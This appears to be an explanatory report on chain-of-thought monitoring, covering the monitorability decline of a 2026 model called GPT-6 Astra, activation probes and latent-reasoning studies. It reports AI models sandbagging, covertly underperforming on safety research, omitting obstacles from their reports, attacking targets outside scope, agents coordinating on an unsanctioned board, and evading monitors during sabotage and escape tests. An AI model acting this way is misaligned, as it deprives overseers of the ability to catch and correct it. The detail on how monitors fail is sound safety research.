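CoT-Control shows that current models have difficulty suppressing a writing habit when asked. It doesn't show that they need the words they fail to avoid, since a model can probably solve a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". This difficulty makes habitual reasoning more useful to a monitor than it would otherwise be, at least until training changes the habit.

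Developers should update what they conclude from a clean chain of thought as models become more or less likely to write about their intent to cheat. Suppose models that intend to cheat write about it 95 percent of the time, and honest models never do. A chain of thought with no sign of cheating then cuts the odds that the model intends to cheat to a twentieth of their earlier value. If cheating models write about it only 10 percent of the time, a clean chain of thought cuts the odds only to nine-tenths. A developer who still relied on the 95 percent figure would underestimate the odds by a factor of 18.

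### What outputs reveal when the plan is latent

An output-only monitor can catch a plan's effects without discovering the plan. The agent that stores the result for one file reports a fortyfold speed-up, but a monitor that can run code could time the function on twenty other files and find no improvement, whether or not the agent wrote about cheating. A reviewer can also find a missing login check without knowing why it is missing. Checks like these don't get weaker as latent planning improves, although the harm may become harder to recognise.

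Without the reasoning, though, the reviewer can't easily tell sabotage from a mistake, and the right response may depend on which it was. A developer would correct a mistake and move on, but after sabotage they would want to stop the agent and review all its earlier work.

Theft of model weights is a better example of actions that look innocent one at a time. Suppose that one agent run in 10,000 is an attempted theft, and that each of ten actions in the run, such as listing the servers, is twice as common in thefts as in honest work. A monitor that judges each action separately never estimates the probability of theft at more than about 0.02 percent, so it lets them all through. If the actions provide independent evidence, a monitor that reads the ten together multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and estimates the probability at about 9 percent, which is enough to justify a closer look.

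That result depends heavily on how much more common each action is in thefts than in legitimate transfers. If each is only 1.2 times as common in thefts, all ten together multiply the odds of theft by about six, and the probability stays below 0.1 percent. If the actions are equally common in both, they provide no evidence, however many the monitor reads. A single sentence of written reasoning can provide much stronger evidence, which latent planning would remove. For example, if a remark about the purpose of the transfer is 1,000 times as common in thefts, adding it to the ten actions raises the probability from the earlier 9 percent to about 99 percent.

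It would also delay detection. In the same example, an output-only monitor has reached a probability of only 0.3 percent after five actions, while a CoT monitor might have read the purpose before the first action. Holding each risky command for approval helps, because the monitor reviews it before it runs. But the monitor may have little reason to refuse until near the end, and some of the early actions may have done damage by then.

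Sandbagging leaves the least evidence in any single output, because a slightly worse answer still looks ordinary. A monitor can look for it only across many tasks. If an honest model would succeed on 80 percent of some kind of task and a sandbagging model succeeds on 76 percent, a monitor needs about 650 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. This assumes the developer knows the honest model's success rate, but if a model has underperformed from the beginning, there is no honest record to compare it with.

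## Frontier models in 2026: what developers and outsiders observed

In March 2026, OpenAI concluded from the low CoT-Control scores that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to CoT monitoring for the time being. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a substantial decrease in monitorability.

Astra could be planning in its activations, writing less out of habit, or deliberately controlling what it writes. Each would lower a monitor's score, but each needs a different remedy. The published tests provide much more evidence about some of these explanations than others.

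### Shorter reasoning

OpenAI ran the tests by Guan and colleagues on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One version of the monitor read only the chain of thought, another read only actions and outputs, and a full-context version read everything. On average, the two versions that could read the chain of thought still did much better than the output-only one. But for most text lengths, those two did worse on Astra than on Sol, while the output-only monitor did better on Astra.

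Most of the drop for the CoT-only monitor occurred because Astra wrote less than Sol at the same effort setting, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests, including one built around impossible coding tasks.

The gap didn't close on two others. One consists of health questions in which a patient's stated opinion could sway the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. As in the thyroid experiment, the reasoning is unfaithful, and writing more of it doesn't fix the problem.

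Only some of Astra's better output-only scores reflect a real improvement. On the health questions and one set of science questions, its final answers acknowledged the outside influence more often than Sol's did. In a sabotage test, however, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra hid them less well. Two further gains came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A developer who fell back on monitoring outputs would be relying partly on Astra being bad at hiding things, and a later model may be better at it.

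OpenAI attributes the decline to models having both less of a tendency to write out their reasoning and less need to do so. Either could produce an empty chain of thought, so telling them apart requires a test in which the model cannot write out its reasoning.

### Half an hour of mathematics in one answer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes. Sol's was close to that of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about 3.3 minutes.

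An 8.6-fold increase is about three doublings in a single release. At METR's pace for work with written reasoning, three doublings would take about 13 months. On the success curve used earlier for Opus 4.5 (with k = 1), a model with Sol's horizon is 95 percent reliable on problems that take a person about 11 seconds, and a model with Astra's horizon is equally reliable on problems that take a little over a minute and a half. That may be long enough to think of the benchmark cheat from the earlier examples, though results in mathematics may not carry over to programming.

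AISI warns that leaked problems may have inflated Astra's figure, but OpenAI's own tests showed a similar pattern. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the answer or in tool calls. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer the no-reasoning setting to customers.

This is good evidence of latent reasoning, so c, the number of dependent steps a model can chain silently, has probably risen, although some of the gain could come from parallel work. It isn't evidence of latent planning, because a score on mathematics problems can't show that a plan shaped what Astra wrote.

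### Control over the text

Because longer reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI compared CoT-Control scores at equal lengths. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions that OpenAI reports and for all eight types of instruction. AISI tested controllability separately and got 93 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol. Control again fell as the reasoning got longer.

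Two published examples show how much the meaning of such a score depends on the instruction. In one, the models had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. Astra complied from the first word, but its calculation was still readable, so a monitor would have lost nothing. In the other, the models had to name an official from his nickname while thinking about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A monitor would learn nothing from this chain of thought, but recalling a name doesn't require one.

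The second example suggests that a model's control over its chain of thought is partly a by-product of its ability to reason without writing. A model that can find the answer in its activations can fill the chain of thought with anything. OpenAI found that the rise in this control correlates with the rise in what its models can do without written reasoning. In September, OpenAI was still looking for the cause. It was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and it had noticed that control grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models.

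Reasoning in odd capitals doesn't show that a model can deceive a monitor, so OpenAI also gave the models harmful side tasks and told them to keep these hidden. In one test, the models did ordinary coding work in an isolated replica of some of OpenAI's internal services while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected weights. Astra evaded the CoT-only monitor much more often than Sol did, particularly at low reasoning effort and when the prompt gave step-by-step instructions for the sabotage.

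Those instructions supplied the plan, so the model hardly needed to plan, silently or otherwise. A second test, in which Astra had to break out of a restricted environment, is more informative about silent planning. Astra sometimes kept that task out of its chain of thought even without guidance. It did so less often at higher effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention the task by mistake.

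Monitors that also saw the actions did far better. A sensitive full-context monitor missed almost nothing in the sabotage test and nothing in the escape test. OpenAI's production system was less reliable because it also has to rate how urgent an alert is, and it sometimes rated Astra's sabotage too low to page the security team.

Monitoring worked less well for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a chain-of-thought monitor designed to detect sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 percent of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's deliberate errors on an internal coding benchmark.

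The first layer of the production monitor had the full transcripts but caught almost none of the WMDP sandbagging by either model. The specialised monitor had found evidence of Sol's sandbagging in the reasoning alone, so readable reasoning helps only if the monitor is checking for the right thing. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

The necessity argument doesn't cover this case, because choosing a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is a short decision. Sol could presumably also have made it without writing out its reasoning, but wrote about it anyway. Astra differs mostly in having more control over whether it writes such decisions down.

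### How far OpenAI's reassurances go

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Part of the evidence is a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, in which the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, against 73 of Sol's.

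However, the count depends on a monitor, so a model that reveals less will get fewer flags for the same conduct. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the published examples of serious misbehaviour, such as using a service's secret key without permission or weakening a deployment safeguard, are visible in the model's actions. It could explain more of the difference in milder categories such as concealed uncertainty.

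Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it may be under evaluation. Astra's reasoning contained remarks to this effect in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

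A model that recognises a test could also try to look more monitorable than it is. OpenAI checked for this by instructing Astra to be more or less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks. Astra could lower its monitorability when told to but seemed unable to raise it, so a good score would be hard to fake, at least on that test.

### Attacks with no written reasoning

Another experiment tested Astra with and without an instruction to hide what it was doing. OpenAI placed a decoy, a vulnerable storage service, next to the system Astra had permission to attack. Astra rarely touched the decoy unprompted, so OpenAI instructed it to attack the decoy and looked only at the attacks that succeeded. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught all of these attacks.

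OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that a monitor was reading only its reasoning, but still didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained only tool calls, with no written reasoning. When OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade the monitor, the monitor caught even fewer attacks. A full-context monitor caught every attack.

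Merely mentioning the monitor made Astra write less, so habit alone can't explain the brevity. OpenAI describes it as a propensity for evasive behaviour. A more innocent explanation is that Astra, which had already been ordered to attack, took a message describing what the monitor could not see as a hint about what the developer wanted. The effect isn't general. In the WMDP test, a similar sentence about monitoring barely changed the monitor's success rate. Even if the innocent explanation is right, a company that relies on the chain of thought still loses the evidence.

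An attack carried out without any written reasoning does not necessarily involve latent planning. Each command returns a result, and the model can use that result to choose its next command, much as the hypothetical weight thief could work from a saved list of servers. The attack then consists of many short decisions that the model doesn't write out, and the activations may never contain a plan. Copying activations between runs, as in the test proposed for the coding agent, could show whether they do.

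### Tasks that still needed writing

OpenAI also tested the case where the argument about dangerous tasks should hold. It chose mathematics problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked each model to solve one secretly during a software job and hide the numerical answer in its code. Neither model could do this undetected. Sol failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its main task. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor always detected that it was working on mathematics.

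OpenAI infers from this that Astra can't hide the reasoning a task depends on in ordinary-looking text, and that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. This is the most direct support for the necessity argument in the published results on frontier models, because the problems were long and the model's work appeared in the transcript even though it had been told to hide it.

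The inference is weaker for sabotage than for mathematics. Number puzzles stand out in the middle of a coding job, and OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics. A model planning a flaw in a login system would reason about logins, which its legitimate work also requires. The more closely the harmful reasoning resembles the task, the less it helps a monitor that the model had to write the reasoning down. In at least one such case in OpenAI's sabotage test, a full-context monitor read everything Astra did and didn't consider it suspicious enough to flag.

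A model with a silent horizon of half an hour can also do a considerably wider range of tasks without written reasoning than Sol could.

Long agentic work in AISI's tests did leave readable traces. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a set of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, its chain of thought considered the question of scope every time, which would have given a CoT monitor a written warning, and Astra often went ahead anyway. AISI adds that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, so its behaviour against real targets could differ.

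The reasoning text is also getting harder to follow. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contains more unclear phrases, although people can generally still understand it. Some preliminary evidence suggests that legibility drops further in the later turns of long tasks.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Around the time of the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping. Gizmodo and other outlets mentioned this report alongside the falling monitorability scores, and many readers concluded that looping had caused the drop.

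Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected, writing that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). TNW also notes that people on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki's main technical claim, that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

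This is compatible with looping, since a model that ran a stack as deep as GPT-4's twice would be exactly at the limit. Such a model would also be roughly on trend, because at the growth rate that Sheffield and colleagues project, depth doubles in about three and a half years, which is the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra. So if Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's depth remains in the familiar range. Outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI hasn't published the depths of these models.

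Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by looping's effect on Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki's figure doesn't resolve this concern, because the number of loops is easy to raise.

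Sify reports that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the link between looping and Astra's decline is much weaker than some headlines implied. The technique is years old, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it explains the results. OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident architectural changes didn't drive the rise in controllability. This leaves open whether they drove the other half of the decline, the ability to reason without writing. A twofold increase in depth since GPT-4 doesn't readily explain an eightfold increase in horizon since Sol, but depth only sets an upper bound, and a new design could help a model use more of its depth.

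### Four factors from GPT-5 to Astra

In November, OpenAI returned to the causes of monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The study examined four factors: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. As proxies for monitorability, it used how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, worked on the study while at OpenAI.

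Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control.

The measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. If a model gives N tokens of real text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N)).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight options. A plausible reason for the link between perplexity and silent reasoning is that text often states a result without its working, so the model has to work out the result within a forward pass to predict it.

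The architecture finding qualifies Pachocki's earlier reply. His own study found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, so modest depth doesn't make such a change harmless. The finding is consistent with the system card, which had ruled out the architecture only as a cause of the rise in controllability.

The new findings on reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile with earlier results. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues had found that it cut controllability more than tenfold in open-weight models, but now it could increase controllability. The direction apparently depends on how developers do the training, so they have to measure the effect each time rather than assume that more reinforcement learning will keep the chain of thought trustworthy.

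Pachocki and colleagues call their proxies imperfect but conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the study compared models from GPT-5 to Astra, and the researchers caution that a model's ability to change its chain of thought doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. In some tests, models with more control over their chain of thought were no better at evading a monitor.

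The pretraining result is the hardest to address because the purpose of pretraining is to make models better at predicting text. A company can more easily stop looping a model's layers or change how it rewards the model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity later do more without written reasoning, and asks every frontier developer to publish perplexity alongside performance without written reasoning. A correlation across successive models can't isolate the effect of perplexity, since newer models also tend to differ in size, data and later training. But a developer who improves all of these together gets the same result whichever is responsible.

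### Poor work on safety research

All the hidden misbehaviour described so far began with an instruction, but OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra doing oddly poor work on safety and alignment tasks in ordinary use. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

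To measure the effect, OpenAI built a coding evaluation that described otherwise matched tasks as either safety research or work to improve capabilities. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden grading list under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. Sol showed no such difference.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. His simpler explanation is that Astra finds these tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse them openly. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits nervousness about the work better than an attempt to hold back safety research. Brief ethical doubts in the chain of thought also sometimes preceded the poor work, which is weak evidence for his explanation.

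It is unclear whether this is latent planning. Astra may decide in its activations to do less and then leave that decision out of its written reasoning. Or it may never decide anything, and the safety framing may only make it hesitate at each step. In that case, there is no plan for a monitor to miss. A decision could also be missing because the written reasoning is short, and nobody has shown that Astra was trying to leave one out. Williams notes that, whatever the motive, the behavior can slow safety research relative to other work.

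Sandbagging is hard to detect from outputs alone, partly because there may be no record of honest performance to compare them with. OpenAI instead compared the model's outputs when the same work was described in two different ways. This method requires a set of matched tasks and someone who suspects which description makes the difference, so it can't stop a single bad answer in time. But it found a pattern that a monitor reading the chain of thought had missed.

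### GPT-6.2 Astra

In the Astra system card, OpenAI wrote that it would not let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises. It promised to share more about its approach in the following months.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer's next major release. According to the card, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

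Better evasion in a test shows control, and perhaps a greater ability to reason silently, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model plans. Leaving obstacles out of the final report is a separate problem. It directly affects output-only monitoring because the monitor sees only that report, and the omission makes poor work look finished.

Mowshowitz expects that OpenAI's CoT monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, if it doesn't already. He grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the full-context monitors detected attacks mainly from the actions, since they stayed near perfect on attacks that the CoT-only monitor often missed.

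### Reasoning transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents running on models from before Astra's release broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August 2026 investigation covered the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

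Server logs can show that a break-in happened, but they are much less useful for explaining why. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The two motives require different fixes, but an agent could run many of the same commands with either one. Written reasoning is one of the few kinds of evidence that can distinguish them.

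A chain of thought can thus be useful to investigators even when it didn't help prevent the harm. Investigators have more time than a live monitor and can compare hundreds of agents, so an agent that wrote down its purpose may help explain the actions of others that didn't. Fewer agents will write down their purpose if their models write less reasoning. If agents that sometimes go straight to tool calls repeated the attack, investigators might have only the messages and commands to work from, and would have to guess much more about why the agents acted as they did.

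### Anthropic, Google and access for outsiders

The published evidence doesn't settle whether Astra is an exception. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind results described in earlier sections concern different models and quantities, and none is equivalent to OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a common set of four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how much monitoring detects, and how much uplift monitoring provides. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. The paper also calls on developers to give third parties access to the chain of thought.

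Outside testers had only partial access to Astra's chain of thought. Apollo could read it on two of its three days of testing. It could not read Sol's at all, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI did not complete its tests of monitorability on agentic tasks, and makes no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice. It also found that the reasoning summaries users receive in place of the raw text were often missing, in up to 80 percent of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. A customer relying on those summaries to monitor Astra would have an output-only monitor for much of such a task.

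## Activation monitoring: whether hidden computation can be read directly

A plan that never reaches the chain of thought must still exist somewhere in the activations, which whoever runs the model can easily record. A developer could therefore argue that latent plans are hidden only from monitors that read text. But it is hard to know which of the thousands of numbers at each token position indicate that an agent is about to cheat.

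### A probe's score and threshold

A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, which matters less for a monitor than it did for evidence of planning. To build a monitor, developers collect runs in which they know whether the model misbehaved and fit a simple formula to the activations. A common choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = w · z + b,

where z is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in z by its weight, adds up the results and b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

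Suppose that when the invented coding agent writes its bland sentence about caches, its activation vector has only two numbers. The trained probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. In one run, z = (1.5, 0.4), so s = 3 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.6 and p = 0.83. In another, z = (0.6, 0.9), so s = −0.7 and p = 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first run before the agent has written any code.

The chance that the run is a cheat depends on how common cheats are as well as on its score. If half the training runs were cheats but only one run in 1,000 is a cheat in real use, a score of 0.83 implies a chance of about 0.5 percent, not 83 percent. Developers therefore set the threshold by its error rates. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 catches 90 percent of cheats and flags 5 percent of honest runs, while a threshold of 0.9 catches 60 percent and flags 0.5 percent. In 10,000 runs with ten cheats, the lower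 threshold catches nine cheats and raises about 500 false alarms. The higher one catches six and raises about 50, but it doesn't flag the run that scored 0.83.

The main obstacle to training a probe is getting labelled examples. Developers can label runs for benchmark cheating by testing the finished code on other files. But they have no real thefts of model weights to learn from, so they would have to stage some, and the probe might learn to recognise the staging instead of the theft.

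### Turning activations into words

Some methods need no labelled examples because they translate activations into text. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the matrix that a model uses to score possible next tokens and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. This works well near the final layer but poorly in early layers, where the model represents information differently.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers used to follow the sum that came to 49, corrects for this difference. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation h_ℓ at position t changes the final-layer activations at that position and later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts:

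J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t.

The readout is then softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where W is the model's own scoring matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It takes little compute, but it can only rank single tokens, so a phrase like "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words.

Other methods produce whole sentences. Researchers can train a language model to answer questions about an activation, or train a system to describe the activation in words and then rebuild it from the description. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, these methods can express relationships that a list of tokens can't, but they require much more computation and may describe things that aren't in the activation. For monitoring, a false account of a model's motives would be worse than a list of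 tokens that is hard to interpret.

### Written and latent reasoning compared

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much a monitor loses when a model reasons in vectors instead of text. They compared four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately and one wrote out its steps. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, fed hidden states back in as inputs before answering. CODI learns to match the internal state that written reasoning produces just before the answer. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each hidden state into a written step.

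The monitors had to detect whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer. The hinted answer was always correct, so giving it was not suspicious in itself. Ferreira and colleagues labelled a case positive only if the model gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it, and the monitors received only the run with the hint. Some of the original models didn't benefit from hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all four to use them and saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees.

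The table gives average scores for monitors that the researchers trained on labelled examples. A score of 1 means that the monitor always ranks a hint-driven answer above another answer, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text monitor read whatever the model wrote, which for three of the models was only the answer. (The scores on familiar questions come from subtracting the published change from the published score on new questions.)

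| Model | Maths: text | Maths: probe | Commonsense: text | Commonsense: probe | New commonsense set: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Written reasoning helped the text monitor in maths because the model often calculated one number and then gave the number the user had suggested. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79 percent of hint-driven cases and 4 percent of the others. In commonsense questions, the model could more easily write plausible reasoning for the suggested answer. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26 percent of hint-driven cases and 7 percent of the others. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-driven cases with reasoning from unrelated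 questions to force a mismatch, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Translating the hidden states with the logit lens raised the text monitor's maths score from 0.81 to 0.89 for both latent models, close to the score for written reasoning. It didn't help on commonsense questions, where SIM-CoT's decoder produced little except phrases beginning with "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability in their tests depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. This is encouraging for this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the probes were reading latent reasoning. The probes in the table used activations at the answer itself, and they did as well or better on the model that didn't reason at all. They were probably detecting signs of copying as the model produced its answer, which is too late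 to warn of a plan, and a model can copy a suggestion without planning to. The SIM-CoT probe also did little better than chance on a new set of commonsense questions, so a probe that scores well in testing may do worse in use.

### Planted intentions in a continuous-thought model

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) reports the best-known result for a probe that works before the answer, 89.4 percent accuracy. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million parameters, to reason in hidden states as COCONUT does. The training data, 10,000 social situations with moral and immoral lines of reasoning, taught the model to respond to two trigger tokens. An arming trigger was meant to start immoral reasoning while the output stayed moral, and a release trigger let that reasoning affect the output.

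The triggers worked as intended. The model's output was moral in 94.2 percent of tests without triggers, 91.7 percent with the arming trigger alone, and 12.4 percent with both. An output-only monitor would therefore have had almost no evidence that the model was armed when only the arming trigger was present.

Ramjee trained probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger. He then tested whether they could distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with neither, whose outputs looked nearly the same. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4 percent at the first hidden state to 58.3 percent at the sixth, near the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral and then suppressing it, and recommends monitoring the early states.

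A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect a lingering trace of the arming trigger's token in the prompt, since that trigger was present in every armed run and absent from every other run, in both training and testing. Such a trace might also fade over six steps. Ramjee's design rules out this problem for the release trigger but not for the arming trigger. A third trigger that had no effect on behaviour would help settle the question, because if the probe flagged that one too, it would be detecting triggers rather than intentions.

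### Readable steps that may not matter

Reading a model's latent reasoning is of little use if the model doesn't depend on it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut short the latent reasoning of small COCONUT and CODI models and made them answer. On two sets of logic problems, the models often gave the same answers with no latent reasoning.

Arithmetic word problems depended on it more, and the hidden states on these problems were often readable. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, so the expected steps are 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers used the logit lens to look for numbers like these in the hidden states. They recovered the expected steps for 71 to 93 percent of correct answers but only 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones.

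The gap is a problem for monitoring because a monitor watching for an unforeseen plan doesn't know which steps to look for, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did. The wrong answers are closer to that situation, since the model did something the researchers didn't expect.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested a three-layer CODI model on chains of simple arithmetic. At each arithmetic step, the model multiplies its current number by the next one in the list, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 7, 9, 3, the middle value is 14 and the answer is 43. They could read the middle value at all six latent steps. They then changed the second number in the list, which made the answer wrong, and copied in activations from a correct run. This repaired the answer only when they copied at the start or at the first two latent steps. A separate test,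 which blocked the answer from drawing on certain positions, suggested that the third and fourth latent steps could also supply the value. The value was still readable at the last two latent steps, but neither test showed that the model used it there.

With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. This is partly because division by 50 can make earlier values irrelevant. Multiplying by 25, for example, leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, depending only on whether the earlier number was even or odd. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, only multiplication by zero erased information in this way, so the model had more to remember. The intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared, but accuracy fell too. This is mildly encouraging, because the model wasn't doing the work equally well in a form the researchers couldn't read.

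How much of this carries over to frontier models is uncertain. Three-layer transformers and GPT-2 have less capacity for hidden computation, but their representations may be less clear. Models with recurrent depth could also differ. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2025 study in which decoding hidden states into tokens gave less meaningful results as one such model ran more loops.

### Readable states in a larger model

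DiffusionGemma is much larger, yet its intermediate states were mostly readable. Engels and colleagues attribute this partly to its design, which pulls those states towards the vectors of ordinary tokens. COCONUT feeds back its final hidden state without that constraint, so the result doesn't show that COCONUT's hidden states would be equally readable.

A monitor also needs to know how the model used the text that the monitor can read. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. It initially favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In an ordinary model, reasoning that comes after the answer can't have influenced it, so a reader would be right to treat it as a justification. In DiffusionGemma, the reasoning helped correct the answer, and only a record of the revisions shows this.

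The finding that DiffusionGemma is about as monitorable as Gemma 4 doesn't cover misbehavior that a model starts on its own, which is the most important case for safety. In one of the public tests, a model could misbehave this way, but DiffusionGemma never did, so the test couldn't show whether a monitor would detect it.

### Thoughts a model could put into words

The strongest case for reading activations directly would be evidence that plans must pass through a small, readable part of the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence of this. It draws on a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The paper claims that Claude models have a similar mechanism, but takes no position on whether they experience anything.

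The proposed workspace consists of the representations that the Jacobian lens picks out, which are the ones a model is ready to put into words. About 25 are active at a time, in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The model can report what is in the workspace, hold something there on request, and use its contents for many different tasks.

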